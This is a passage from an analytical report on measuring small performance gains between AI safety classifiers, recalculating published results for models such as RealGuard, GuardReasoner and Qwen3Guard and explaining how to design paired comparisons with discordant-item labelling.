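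If two classifiers find the same number of harmful items in the same traffic, their recall is equal, even if nobody knows how many harmful items each missed. But this comparison doesn't show their absolute precision, so a doubling in precision could be from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

Early partners' results can't fill that gap, because each platform has different traffic and measured a different outcome. At fal, which hosts AI image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

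ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) welcomes the card's explanation of why precision on a held-out set can differ so much from precision on real traffic. It says organisations need this information to set thresholds and plan review capacity. ROOST, which makes free safety software, was a launch partner, so it was not a neutral reviewer.

In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) also commend the detail on precision and recall. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST. They are more critical of a disparity that the card discloses. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. That gap is many times larger than a typical leaderboard lead, and an overall recall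 figure would hide it.

### When half a point matters

At high volume, a gain too small to see on a leaderboard can affect many people. Suppose an operator handles ten million messages a day, 1% of them harmful, and blocks whatever the classifier flags. The other 9.9 million are harmless, so lowering the false-alarm rate by half a percentage point prevents 49,500 wrongful blocks a day.

How much users notice a gain depends on the starting rate. The table assumes 90% recall and, in the last column, that false alarms occur at random (own calculations).

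| False-alarm rate | Wrongful blocks avoided per day | Precision | Chance that a user sending ten harmless messages is blocked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% → 4.5% | 49,500 | 15.4% → 16.8% | 40% → 37% |
| 1.0% → 0.5% | 49,500 | 47.6% → 64.5% | 9.6% → 4.9% |

False alarms cluster on certain topics, such as medicine or crime fiction, so they would affect fewer users, but repeatedly. For those users, the gain could be much larger than average.

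On the WildGuardTest prompts, either of these improvements would remove about five false alarms and raise F1 by only 0.3 points (own calculation). Many readers would dismiss that as noise, and 945 harmless prompts are usually too few to show that the gain is real.

The practical value of a full F1 point can vary greatly depending on whether it comes from fewer false alarms or fewer misses. A classifier with an F1 of 89 gains a point on these prompts by raising about 17 fewer false alarms or missing about 14 fewer harmful prompts. If the rates carried over to the ten million messages, the first improvement would prevent about 178,000 wrongful blocks a day, while the second would catch about 1,900 more harmful messages a day (own calculations). If a developer reports only F1, the operator can't tell which improvement they would get.

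### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate fits an operator's decision better. The operator decides how many false alarms are tolerable. If reviewers can handle 30,000 a day among 9.9 million harmless messages, the limit is about 0.3%. The tester then sets each classifier's threshold so that it flags that share of harmless items, and compares what share of the harmful items each one catches. Prevalence doesn't affect the result, and no classifier can gain by flagging more or less than its rivals.

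Measuring recall at the same false-positive rate would settle the comparison between classifiers A and B, whose results could come from a single model at two thresholds. If A's threshold is raised until it wrongly flags only 3.1% of harmless prompts, its recall may also fall to 85%, in which case the two are equally good at that limit. If A still catches 88% of harmful prompts, it is better there, with a three-point gain in recall that the equal F1 scores didn't show.

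The measure needs many harmless items. A 1% limit allows nine false alarms on the WildGuardTest prompts, and a threshold that produces nine there could have a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% to 1.8% (own calculation, Wilson interval). A 0.1% limit allows none on that set, and a tester would need about 10,000 harmless items to expect ten false alarms at that rate. The measure also requires a score for each item. If a classifier outputs only a verdict, a tester can report its recall and false-alarm rate together, and an operator can then work out precision and cost at their own prevalence.

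## Published gains recalculated

RealGuard is a good test case for these checks because its developers, Liu and colleagues, ran the rival classifiers themselves, trained their own model three times, and published accuracy and recall as well as F1. The 8-billion-parameter version has a mean F1 of 84.91 across prompt harm, refusal and response harm. GuardReasoner, the classifier it starts from, has 83.95, so the claimed gain is 0.96 points.

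GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before each verdict, which takes about 270 tokens per item. RealGuard learns to feed its internal state back in as the next input instead, once or twice for most items, and then outputs its three labels.

### What the three training runs establish

Liu and colleagues used a t-test to compare the mean F1 of their three RealGuard runs with GuardReasoner's score. The p-value was 0.005, or 0.012 after Holm's correction for the three model sizes, and the 95% interval for the gain was 0.67 to 1.25 points. The test shows that retraining RealGuard would probably give a similar score on the same items. It treats GuardReasoner's score as fixed and doesn't account for how the gain might change on a new sample of items.

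The p-value also depends on an unusually small spread. The mean F1 has a standard deviation of 0.12 across the three runs, but the standard deviations of the three task scores imply one of about 0.27 if the scores vary independently. The run that did best on prompts seems to have done worst on responses, so the differences cancelled out in the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.27, the p-value would be 0.025 (own calculations).

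A control experiment gives better evidence that the method itself helps. The researchers kept training GuardReasoner with written reasoning under otherwise matched settings, and it reached a mean F1 of 83.61, compared with 85.02 for a RealGuard run. Extra training alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, although each figure comes from a single run.

### The gain task by task

The table splits the 0.96 points by task. The intervals estimate sampling variation between test items, using the approximate accuracy-to-F1 conversion introduced with the minimum detectable gain. They assume that the discordant share is 4% on ToxicChat, XSTest and the refusal sets and 8% elsewhere, and that a third of the refusal items are refusals (own calculations).

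| Task | Items | F1 gain | Approximate 95% interval | Change in accuracy | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm | 6,956 | +1.84 | 0.5 to 3.2 | +1.38 | −1.28 |
| Refusal | 2,174 | +0.40 | −0.9 to 1.7 | +0.29 | +0.42 |
| Response harm | 7,794 | +0.62 | −0.5 to 1.7 | −0.10 | +3.15 |
| **Mean** | | **+0.96** | **0.2 to 1.7** | | |

The interval for the mean is more than twice as wide as the published one, but it still excludes zero. Prompts account for almost two-thirds of the gain.

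Accuracy on prompts rises from 88.51% to 89.89%, a net gain of about 96 prompts. If exactly one of the two classifiers is correct on 8% of prompts, z is 4.1. That share can't exceed 21.6%, the sum of their error rates, and even at that limit z would be 2.5 (own calculations, treating prompts as independent).

On refusals, the accuracy gain is about six items out of 2,174. At a discordant share of 4%, z is 0.7, so chance could easily explain the gain.

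### Fewer flags on prompts

RealGuard has higher accuracy on prompts than GuardReasoner but lower recall, which suggests that it flags fewer prompts. The scores on individual test sets are consistent with this. The last column shows how scores change when Qwen3Guard-8B switches from strict to loose mode, which changes only the operating point (differences calculated from the published scores).

| Prompt set | GuardReasoner-8B | RealGuard-8B | Change | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict to loose |
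|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 78.55 | 81.18 | +2.63 | +14.13 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 72.15 | 76.29 | +4.14 | +12.83 |
| HarmBench prompts | 91.61 | 92.48 | +0.87 | −1.49 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.50 | 99.16 | −0.34 | −2.06 |
| WildGuardTest | 89.06 | 88.28 | −0.78 | −3.07 |
| AegisSafetyTest | 90.58 | 89.31 | −1.27 | −15.39 |

The signs match on every set except HarmBench, where RealGuard's score has a standard deviation of 4.08 across training runs. The two largest gains are on the permissive sets that dominate the item-weighted average. If all six sets were weighted equally, the gain on prompts would shrink from 1.84 to 0.88 points (own calculation).

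Flagging less probably doesn't explain all of RealGuard's gain, though. Switching Qwen3Guard to loose mode raises accuracy by 5.6 points and lowers recall by 16.9. At that ratio, RealGuard's 1.28-point drop in recall would account for about 0.4 points of its 1.38-point accuracy gain (own calculation). This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from a different classifier and is an average over a large shift. Comparing RealGuard and GuardReasoner at equal recall would show whether any gain remains.

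Training data can't easily explain the gain either, because RealGuard improves by 3.5 points on the prompt sets that have no matching training source and by only 1.2 points on those that have one (own calculation).

An operator would usually welcome the change. If the loss of recall applied evenly to the 2,210 harmful prompts, RealGuard would miss about 28 more of them and raise about 124 fewer false alarms. In 10,000 messages, 1% of them harmful, that would mean one or two more misses and about 260 fewer false alarms (own calculations). Ordinary messages are easier to classify than test prompts, so the real reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller.

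The smallest RealGuard, with 1 billion parameters, gains 1.7 points on prompts overall, but its F1 on the HarmBench prompts falls from 97.0 to 85.6. Since all 239 of those prompts are harmful, the scores imply that it misses about 60 of them, up from 14 (own calculation). HarmBench carries only 3% of the weight in the average, so this loss barely affects the overall result.

Disguised prompts are also a weak point for RealGuard. Liu and colleagues tested the classifiers on 3,095 adversarial examples, most of them from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. RealGuard-8B scored 92.60 and GuardReasoner-8B 93.64. The 1-billion-parameter RealGuard trailed GuardReasoner by 2.8 points, and the 3-billion-parameter one led by 0.08. An operator mainly worried about jailbreaks has no reason to expect an improvement from RealGuard-8B.

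### More flags on responses

RealGuard shows the opposite pattern on responses. Its recall rises by 3.15 points while its accuracy falls by 0.10, so the extra harmful responses it catches come with at least as many extra false alarms.

F1 still rises because catching a harmful response raises it more than a false alarm lowers it. At an F1 of 70, one more harmful response caught offsets 1.9 extra false alarms (own calculation).

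RealGuard's entire gain on response classification comes from SafeRLHF, where both classifiers score between 69 and 73. It improves by 2.51 points there and loses 0.03 points on the other four response sets together (own calculation). Flagging every response without reading it scores almost as high on SafeRLHF, so a classifier that flags more responses there loses little for its false alarms.

### The headline figure of 1.76 points

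The abstract of the RealGuard paper reports gains of up to 1.76 points, the result for the 3-billion-parameter model. Most of that gain comes from refusals, where F1 rises by 3.81 points, compared with 0.48 on prompts and 1.01 on responses.

The 449 XSTest replies account for 0.80 of the 1.76 points of refusal gain (own calculation), largely because GuardReasoner-3B does unusually badly on them. Its F1 is 81.1, compared with 91.1 for the smaller GuardReasoner-1B and 93.4 for the larger GuardReasoner-8B. RealGuard-3B scores 92.7, about what one would expect for its size. RealGuard-3B does fix a problem in GuardReasoner-3B, but the size of that improvement is weak evidence of how much the method would help a classifier without the problem.

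### Whether RealGuard ranks first

Liu and colleagues report that RealGuard-8B has the highest mean F1 of the classifiers they evaluated, although it isn't first on any of the three tasks. Qwen3Guard leads on prompts and refusals, and CoLaGuard, which also reasons without writing text, leads on responses by 0.06 points. RealGuard has the highest mean because it is close to the top on all three.

That ranking uses the same Qwen3Guard mode for prompts and responses. An operator can set the mode separately for each, and doing so changes the order.

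| Classifier and mode | Prompts | Refusals | Responses | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealGuard-8B | 82.82 | 90.30 | 81.60 | 84.91 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose throughout | 83.72 | 90.73 | 79.06 | 84.50 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict throughout | 76.46 | 90.73 | 81.27 | 82.82 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose for prompts and strict for responses | 83.72 | 90.73 | 81.27 | 85.24 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, loose for prompts and strict for responses | 83.71 | 91.08 | 81.10 | 85.30 |

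The last two means are own calculations. With split modes, RealGuard's lead of 0.39 points over Qwen3Guard-4B becomes a deficit of 0.39.

Like the Qwen Team's best-mode average, this comparison picks the modes after seeing the test scores, so it doesn't prove that Qwen3Guard is better. But it picks only one mode per task instead of one per test set, and a lead that such a limited choice can reverse is too fragile to support a ranking. Differences of 0.4 points are also well within sampling variation between items.

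These objections don't apply to RealGuard's speed. RealGuard-8B takes 57 milliseconds per item and GuardReasoner-8B takes 792, so RealGuard is about 14 times faster. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions are 15.7 and 12.6 times faster than their GuardReasoner counterparts. If an auditor wants an explanation, a separate small model writes one in another 245 milliseconds. The main reason to replace GuardReasoner with RealGuard is this speed, which comes with no loss of average F1. RealGuard has no such advantage over Qwen3Guard, whose 8-billion-parameter version takes 64 milliseconds and whose 4-billion-parameter version takes 54.

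### Gains with published paired tests

Few developers of safety classifiers publish paired tests, but three papers do, and their results allow firmer conclusions about sampling chance.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had classifiers sort 324 actions proposed by a computer-using agent into allowed, unrelated to the task, and unsafe. A paired bootstrap puts Gemini 3 Pro Preview's lead over GPT 5.1 at 16.6 accuracy points, plus or minus 5.9, which is clearly more than sampling chance would explain. GPT 5.1's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 3.1 points, plus or minus 6.2, so it could be due to sampling chance.

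The widths of these intervals imply that, in both comparisons, only one of the two models is right on about 32% of the items. Gemini alone is right on about 79 items and GPT 5.1 alone on about 25. In the other comparison, GPT 5.1 alone is right on about 58 and Claude alone on about 48. At that rate of disagreement, a test set would need about 2,650 items to detect a true gain of 3.1 points with 80% power (own calculations).

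Gemini 3 Pro Preview's lead has a different weakness because the model also wrote the proposed actions for 217 of the 324 items. An agent running on Claude wrote the other 107. The published accuracies imply that Gemini got 54 more items right than GPT 5.1. It led by 52 on the items with actions it had written and by only two on the rest (own calculation).

Gemini's own proposals may be easier for it to judge. Another explanation is that nearly all the unrelated actions are in the part Gemini wrote, and GPT 5.1 recognised only 37% of unrelated actions. Repeating the test with actions written by another model would distinguish between the two explanations.

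In full tasks, adding Gemini as a guard made little difference. Unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3%, or from 17 to 15 of 45 tasks. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe. If both changes to unsafe runs count as improvements, an exact paired test gives p = 0.5 (own calculation). Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also call the improvement small.

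Majhi and colleagues ran McNemar's test on 30 pairs of jailbreak detectors and found a significant difference in 29. The exception was Mamba against PromptGuard on the set that is 97% harmful. Most of the gaps they report are very large, such as 1,962 prompts to 130, so we can learn little from them about small leaderboard gains.

In their comparisons between detectors that run on an ordinary processor, the accuracy gaps are closer to the usual one or two points. The table shows five of the seven pairs they list for 5,924 prompts. LightGBM and Random Forest combine many decision trees. Each SVM draws a single boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, based on how often words or character sequences occur.

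| Higher-scoring and lower-scoring detector | F1 gain | Discordant prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM over Random Forest | 1.29 | 108 to 31 | below 0.0001 |
| LightGBM over character SVM | 1.06 | 121 to 54 | below 0.0001 |
| LightGBM over word SVM | 0.64 | 94 to 54 | 0.0013 |
| Word SVM over character SVM | 0.42 | 85 to 58 | 0.029 |
| Word SVM over combined SVM | 0.07 | 40 to 35 | 0.64 |

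After Holm's correction for the seven pairs, the 0.42-point gain is no longer significant, but the gains of 0.64 points and above still are (own calculation).

LightGBM's lead over the word SVM is statistically significant (p = 0.0013), but it amounts to 40 prompts. The lead doesn't carry over to five jailbreak collections left out of training, where LightGBM has an F1 of 41.2 and the word SVM has 42.4. LightGBM is also about 15 times slower and costs $2.77 per million requests, compared with $0.17 for the SVM. An operator could still reasonably choose the SVM.

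The two leads that He and colleagues tested belong to JudiAct, their guard for chatbots that can see images. JudiAct can allow, warn, review or refuse. They scored the answers users would finally receive on nine benchmarks. Using JudiAct before the chatbot answers gives the lead of 1.49 points, with an interval of 0.66 to 2.38. Using it to check the finished answer gives the lead of 0.81 points, with an interval of 0.14 to 1.60, which narrowly misses statistical significance after Holm's correction.

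The larger gain is real for this trained model, but most of it comes from one benchmark. JudiAct beats its rival by 9.4 points on MM-SafetyBench, leads on four other benchmarks and trails on four. Its average lead in the main results table is 1.42 points, which falls to 0.43 without MM-SafetyBench (own calculation).

The smaller gain combines two large differences in opposite directions. JudiAct scores 4.1 points lower than its rival on the five benchmarks about suppressing harm and 7.3 points higher on the four about giving useful help in context, so its average across all nine is slightly higher. An operator who cares mainly about stopping harm would prefer the rival.

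The models compared with JudiAct could only allow or refuse, so part of its lead may come from having more options. When He and colleagues reduced its output to safe or unsafe, its F1 on the WildGuardTest prompts was 82.4. That was below the 88.8 for GuardReasoner-VL-Eco-3B, which JudiAct had beaten by 1.49 points.

### Larger gains

Larger gains usually pass a significance test, but they can still fail the other checks. In 2024, WildGuard's average F1 on five public prompt sets was 86.1 (calculated from its published scores), compared with 74.4 for the original Llama Guard. That 11.7-point lead is far larger than sampling chance would explain. On AegisSafetyTest alone, the gap was 15.3 points, and the set is large enough to detect a true gain of about 6.4 points even between two classifiers with a discordant share of 32% (own calculation).

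A later comparison suggests that much of a lead like this can come from the operating point. Liu and colleagues reran WildGuard and a newer model, Llama Guard 3, on the same 6,956 prompts. WildGuard leads by 9.0 points on F1 but by only 0.9 on accuracy, because it catches far more harmful prompts (90% average recall against 63%) but also raises many more false alarms. On OpenAI Moderation, where the labels are permissive, Llama Guard 3 leads by 6.6 points.

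GuardReasoner's gain over WildGuard is better supported. In the same reruns, GuardReasoner-8B leads by 2.27 points on mean F1 and has higher accuracy on all three tasks. On responses, it gets about 127 more items right, which would be significant however often the two classifiers differ in correctness. The gain on prompts is significant unless they differ in correctness on more than 22% of prompts (own calculations). That gain depends heavily on ToxicChat, as the split by training source showed. GuardReasoner also takes almost 11 times as long per item.

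Fixing a scoring error can also produce a large gain. Addagada (2026), in *Semalith v1.4*, describes a small classifier with 22 output classes, eleven of which mark ordinary financial topics such as card services or insurance. The original scoring script counted these as harmful, along with every other class except "benign". Correcting that rule raised F1 on ToxicChat by 10.5 points without retraining. Anyone who compared a rival model with the old score would have overstated the rival's advantage by the same amount.

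Addagada also prints a 95% interval for each score. The results table marks nine scores as better in version 1.4 than in version 1.3, but in seven cases the older score lies inside the newer one's interval. One of the seven is a fall in false alarms from 0.5% to zero on 208 harmless prompts, a difference of one prompt. A paired test might still confirm some of these improvements. The 8.6-point drop in F1 on ToxicChat is well outside the interval.

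The largest gain may rest on unequal training data. Majhi and colleagues report that LightGBM beats Gemma-2-2B, a fine-tuned language model, by 26.1 F1 points (94.8 to 68.7) on prompts disguised with swapped letters and invisible characters. The 94.8 comes from their main table, but an appendix lists 34.6 for LightGBM alone on a test set with the same name, about half of Gemma's score.

The same appendix lists LightGBM at 99.1 on the five left-out jailbreak collections, compared with 41.2 in the main table. Both discrepancies would make sense if the appendix used a LightGBM model trained on ordinary prompts from all nine sources, while the main table used one trained separately for each test, including on disguised prompts. In that case, the 26-point lead might compare a detector trained on disguised text with one that was not. Neither could be credited with the gain unless both had the same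 training data.

### Verdicts

In the table, "not tested" means nobody has rechecked the labels on the items where the two classifiers disagree. Sizes are in F1 points unless marked otherwise.

| Claim | Size | Comparable scores | Sampling chance | Labels and policies | Training data | Value in use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealGuard-8B over GuardReasoner-8B | +0.96 | Same items, different operating points | Prompts pass; refusals and responses fail | Not tested; gains mainly on permissive prompt sets | Same sources | Fewer false alarms on prompts; 14 times faster | Real on prompts, partly from flagging less |
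| RealGuard-3B over GuardReasoner-3B | +1.76 | Same items | Passes | Not tested | Same sources | 12.6 times faster | Real, but almost half comes from 449 replies |
| RealGuard-8B in first place | +0.39 over Qwen3Guard-4B | Order depends on Qwen3Guard's mode | Fails | Not tested | Different sources | No speed advantage | Not shown |
| GuardReasoner-8B over WildGuard | +2.27 | Same items, both rerun | Passes | Not tested | Prompt lead comes from ToxicChat, a training source | 11 times slower | Real, but depends on the mix of test sets |
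| Gemini 3 Pro Preview over GPT 5.1 | +16.6 accuracy | Same items and prompt | Passes | Not tested | Gemini wrote two-thirds of the actions | As a guard, two fewer unsafe completions in 45 tasks | Real on this set; may not carry over |
| GPT 5.1 over Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +3.1 accuracy | Same items and prompt | Fails | Not tested | Claude's agent produced a third of the actions | Unknown | Not shown |
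| LightGBM over word SVM | +0.64 | Same items | Passes | Not tested | Lead reverses on new sources | 40 more prompts right at 16 times the cost | Real on familiar sources only |
| LightGBM over Gemma-2-2B, disguised prompts | +26.1 | Two conflicting scores for LightGBM | Passes if the higher score is right | Not tested | Possibly unequal | A fifth of the cost | Unresolved |
| JudiAct over its best rival, before the answer | +1.49 on a nine-benchmark score | Rivals had two actions, JudiAct four | Passes, with one training seed | AI judge; people agreed with it on 80% to 92% of a sample | No complete test cases found in training data | Mixed across benchmarks | Real for this model, mostly from one benchmark |
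| JudiAct over its best rival, after the answer | +0.81 on the same score | Rivals had two actions, JudiAct four | Fails after correction | Same AI judge | No complete test cases found in training data | More useful help, less harm suppressed | Not shown |
| WildGuard over Llama Guard, 2024 | +11.7 | Different operating points | Passes | Different policies | Not tested | Probably more harm caught and more false alarms | Real, but F1 probably overstates it |

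## Designing a comparison that can detect a small gain

Most of the published claims above share two weaknesses: too few test items for the size of the gain, and no recheck of the labels on the items where the classifiers differ. Someone who plans a comparison in advance can avoid both, usually with less labelling than a public test set requires. The steps are:

1. Write down the safety policy and the smallest gain worth acting on.
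2. Fix each classifier's operating point on separate data.
3. Run both classifiers on a few hundred unlabelled items from the intended traffic and count how often they disagree.
4. Calculate the sample size from that share and the smallest gain.
5. Draw new items from the same traffic and run both classifiers on all of them.
6. Have people label the discordant items, and a random sample of the others, without seeing either verdict.
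7. Run the paired test once, on the full sample.
8. Publish both classifiers' output for every item, with the labels.

The smallest gain worth acting on depends on the operator's costs. In a hypothetical case, switching classifiers costs $20,000, each wrong verdict costs $0.20 to correct, and the operator expects ten million messages before the next switch. A one-percentage-point gain in accuracy would prevent 100,000 wrong verdicts and save $20,000, just enough to cover the switch, so a smaller gain isn't worth detecting. If misses cost much more than false alarms, the operator should set a separate minimum for each.

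*Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, is a good model for step 2. The classifier's developers fitted its thresholds on a validation set, then ran it on public test sets without retuning. The data used to set a threshold can change it a lot. Neves and colleagues got 0.65 from separate data, but 0.80 gave the highest F1 on their JailbreakBench test. Both classifiers in a comparison need the same opportunity for tuning, on the same validation data.

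### A one-point gain, worked through

If two classifiers disagree on 8% of items, the power formula gives a sample of about 6,300 items to detect a true gain of one accuracy point with 80% power. Only the 500 or so items on which the classifiers disagree need labels, because the other 5,800 or so can't affect the accuracy gap.

With 504 discordant items, the new classifier should be right on about 284 and the older one on 220. The result is significant on an exact test if the split is at least 275 to 229 (own calculation).

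The number of labels needed depends strongly on how often the classifiers disagree. The table gives the number of items to run, then the number to label (own calculations, assuming 80% power and correct labels).

| Discordant share | Gain of 0.5 points | Gain of 1 point | Gain of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12,500 / 500 | 3,100 / 125 | 780 / 31 |
| 8% | 25,100 / 2,000 | 6,300 / 500 | 1,600 / 125 |
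| 16% | 50,200 / 8,000 | 12,500 / 2,000 | 3,100 / 500 |

If the discordant share doubles, the comparison requires running twice as many items and labeling four times as many. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proves that this is the best possible rate. Labeling items without first checking where the models disagree multiplies the number of labels needed by about one over the discordant share, or roughly 12 when that share is 8%.

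Sometimes no labels are necessary, because the accuracy gap between two classifiers can't be larger than the share of items on which they disagree. If they disagree on only 40 of 6,300 items, the gap is almost certainly below one point. Balachandran uses this as the first stage of a procedure for checking that an updated model is no more than a set margin worse than the old one. With a margin of one point, 56% of the checks on acceptable updates ended at that stage. Among harmless updates that changed more than 1% of the answers, the median check took 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the tester labelled every item. The tests used classifiers of images, documents and short texts, not harm classifiers, but the argument applies to any classifier whose verdict is either right or wrong.

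Step 7 includes the word "once" because a tester who checks the result after every batch of labels, and stops as soon as it is significant, is more likely to find a false gain. Balachandran instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the tester looks. They are wider than ordinary intervals, so they are better suited to an operator who wants to stop early than to a developer with a fixed sample.

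### Why F1 needs more labels

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of items the classifier flags plus the number that are harmful. The tester can count the flagged items without labels. But the harmful items include those that both classifiers caught and those that both missed, and nobody has labelled either group.

Suppose that each classifier flags 1,000 of the 6,300 items, and that labels on the items where they disagree show the new classifier catching 32 more harmful items and raising 32 fewer false alarms. Its accuracy gain is 64 items, or one percentage point, however the remaining items are labeled. Its F1 gain is 64 / (1,000 + the total number of harmful items), which is 3.6 points if 800 items are harmful and 2.9 if 1,200 are.

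Labelling a random sample of the agreed items is enough to settle this. If 1,000 items are really harmful, 500 extra labels would be enough to estimate that number to within about 170, which would put the F1 gain between 2.9 and 3.5 points. Sampling variation in the lead is much larger, at about 2.2 points either way, so labelling the rest of the agreed items would add little (own calculations). Measuring the F1 gain therefore takes about 1,000 labels here instead of 500.

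Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, tried to avoid the extra labels when updating a model that checks recordings from implanted heart monitors for an irregular rhythm. The old and new models disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those. To calculate specificity, the share of normal recordings that a model correctly passes, the researchers assumed values from an earlier study for the prevalence and the old model's error rates.

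They estimated the new model's specificity at 87.5%, close to the 88.9% they measured on a second, fully labelled set. The gains differed more. They had assumed a specificity of 72.7% for the old model, but it was 81.4% on the second set, so the improvement was 14.8 points by the first method and 7.5 by the second (own calculation). The two sets came from different patients, so both figures could be right for their own data. Still, anyone who borrows a baseline from older data should check it with a small random sample.

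Scores that use a classifier's confidence need even more labels. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) compared sets of four or eight small models in 108 conditions. Labelling every item on which any two models disagreed, about 21% of the items on average, was always enough to identify the most accurate model. It was never enough to identify the best model on a measure that penalises confident mistakes more heavily, because two models can give the same wrong answer with different confidence. For that measure, even the smallest sufficient set of labels covered 56% to 57% of the items on average. Operators who send low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers should plan for this extra labelling.

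Many operators don't need F1, because the discordant items show how many more harmful messages the new classifier catches and how many fewer false alarms it raises per 6,300 messages.

If harm is rare, though, 6,300 messages contain too few harmful ones to measure a change in recall. Detecting a three-point gain in recall takes about 870 harmful messages if the classifiers disagree on 10% of them. At 1% prevalence, that means collecting 87,000 messages. If the classifiers disagree on 2% of all traffic, people would have to label only those disagreements, about 1,740 messages (own calculation). That is still a lot of work, but almost no one could label all 87,000.

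### Keeping the verdicts from the annotators

Labelling only discordant items makes the comparison very sensitive to bias, because every label counts for one classifier and against the other. Suppose two classifiers are equally good and disagree on 504 items. On a tenth of those, the annotators are unsure and go along with the new classifier's verdict, which is shown on their screen. They judge the rest fairly and split them evenly. The new classifier then wins by about 277 to 227, a significant lead of 0.8 points that comes entirely from showing annotators its verdicts (own calculation).

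Annotators therefore shouldn't see the verdicts, the confidence scores or any explanation that a classifier wrote. They also shouldn't be able to guess the verdicts from how the items are grouped, for example if one batch contains only items that the new classifier alone flagged. Mixing in the random sample of agreed items, in random order, helps prevent this and requires no extra annotation if the tester already needs that sample for F1.

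The choice of which items to label must not depend on the correct label either. Balachandran gives the example of a team sending an item for review because a user complained about it. Such items are more likely to be mistakes by the classifier then in use, so including them would make its replacement look better than it is. If the tester can't label every discordant item, labeling a random sample is safe. An AI model may also set each item's chance of selection if it does so before anyone knows the label, no item's chance is zero, and the analysis weights the items to account for those chances.

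### One label per item or several

The 500 labels in the example would be enough only if all were correct. Discordant items tend to be hard, so a tester should measure label accuracy on them in a small pilot. If two annotators independently label 100 discordant items and disagree on 32, each is right about 80% of the time (assuming the items are equally hard and the errors independent). By the gap formula, the tester then needs 17,400 items instead of 6,300, and about 1,400 of them need labels.

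The tester could instead have three people label each discordant item and use the majority answer. The labels would be more accurate, so the sample could be smaller. The table compares the two plans for the same one-point gain (own calculations, 80% power).

| Accuracy of one annotator | One label: items run | One label: labels | Three labels: items run | Three labels: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
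| 90% | 9,800 | 780 | 7,000 | 1,700 |
| 80% | 17,400 | 1,400 | 10,000 | 2,400 |
| 70% | 39,200 | 3,100 | 19,400 | 4,700 |

Dorner and Hardt prove that a tester with a fixed and large enough budget of labels has the best chance of picking the better of two classifiers by labelling each item once, rather than labelling fewer items several times and taking the majority. The better classifier here is the one that agrees more often with the annotators' majority verdict.

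The case of three labels per item shows why. If each annotator is right with probability q, majority voting multiplies the expected gap by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. Spending the same labels on three times as many items helps more, because it reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The full proof needs more precise bounds on the probability of picking the wrong classifier, and it covers only large budgets. For small budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked by computer nearly five billion combinations of classifier accuracy, label accuracy and gap, and one label per item was best in every case.

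In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues analysed nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations. They recommend one rating per item when the budget is fixed, but warn that other tasks may differ. In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021), assigning each item to a single worker also took the least labelling to find the better of two models.

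The theorem assumes that most annotators would get each item right, that their mistakes don't favour the worse classifier, and that unlabelled items cost almost nothing. The last assumption matters more when people label only the discordant items. At 80% accuracy, the single-label plan saves about 1,000 labels but needs 7,400 more items, so it costs more if collecting and running an item costs more than about a seventh of a label. Dorner and Hardt mention a compromise in which a third person labels an item only if the first two disagree. That would take about 1,860 labels here, and would be cheaper than the single-label plan if an item costs more than about a sixteenth of a label (own calculations). One label per item is probably still cheaper for messages from an operator's own logs, but probably not for prompts that experts write by hand.

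### When a test needs many raters

Research on rater variance seems to give the opposite advice. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used real toxicity and offensiveness data to simulate a pool of human raters and two models. One model's answers followed the same distribution as the humans', and the other's followed it with some added distortion. The researchers varied the number of items and the number of answers per item to see when a significance test could tell the models apart.

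The main measure was mean absolute error, the distance between the average human rating of an item and the model's average rating. With 1,000 items, reaching significance took at least 25 raters per item, and for a fixed budget, as many as 100 raters per item could be worthwhile. On another measure, which only counts the items where one model comes closer to the human average than the other, adding items helped more than adding raters.

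Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for categorical ratings in *Forest vs Tree*. For every dataset, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on at least one measure, but nearly always with more than ten raters per item.

Much of the disagreement with Dorner and Hardt comes from wanting to measure different things. A second label on the same item makes a majority verdict only a little more certain, but measuring the spread of opinion takes more than one label, because a single label can't distinguish a comment that 55% of people find toxic from one that 95% do. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives two examples that get the same plurality label, although raters lean much more clearly towards "toxic" on one of them.

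The best number of ratings per item depends on the dataset as well as the target. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) also tested plain accuracy against the plurality vote. One rating per item was best on a large set of social media comments, as the theorem predicts, but 40 were best on the DICES chatbot conversations.

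The way the models were simulated may explain that. Each model gives as many answers per item as there are raters, and its verdict is its most common answer, so adding raters makes the models' verdicts steadier as well as the labels. Most harm classifiers give one fixed verdict and would not benefit in this way. The simulated gap is also large, because the experimenters replaced 30% of the weaker model's answers at random. When they replaced only 20%, the best number of raters for F1 on DICES fell from 40 to one in one version of the simulation. These results are therefore weak evidence about how many raters are needed to test for a one-point gain.

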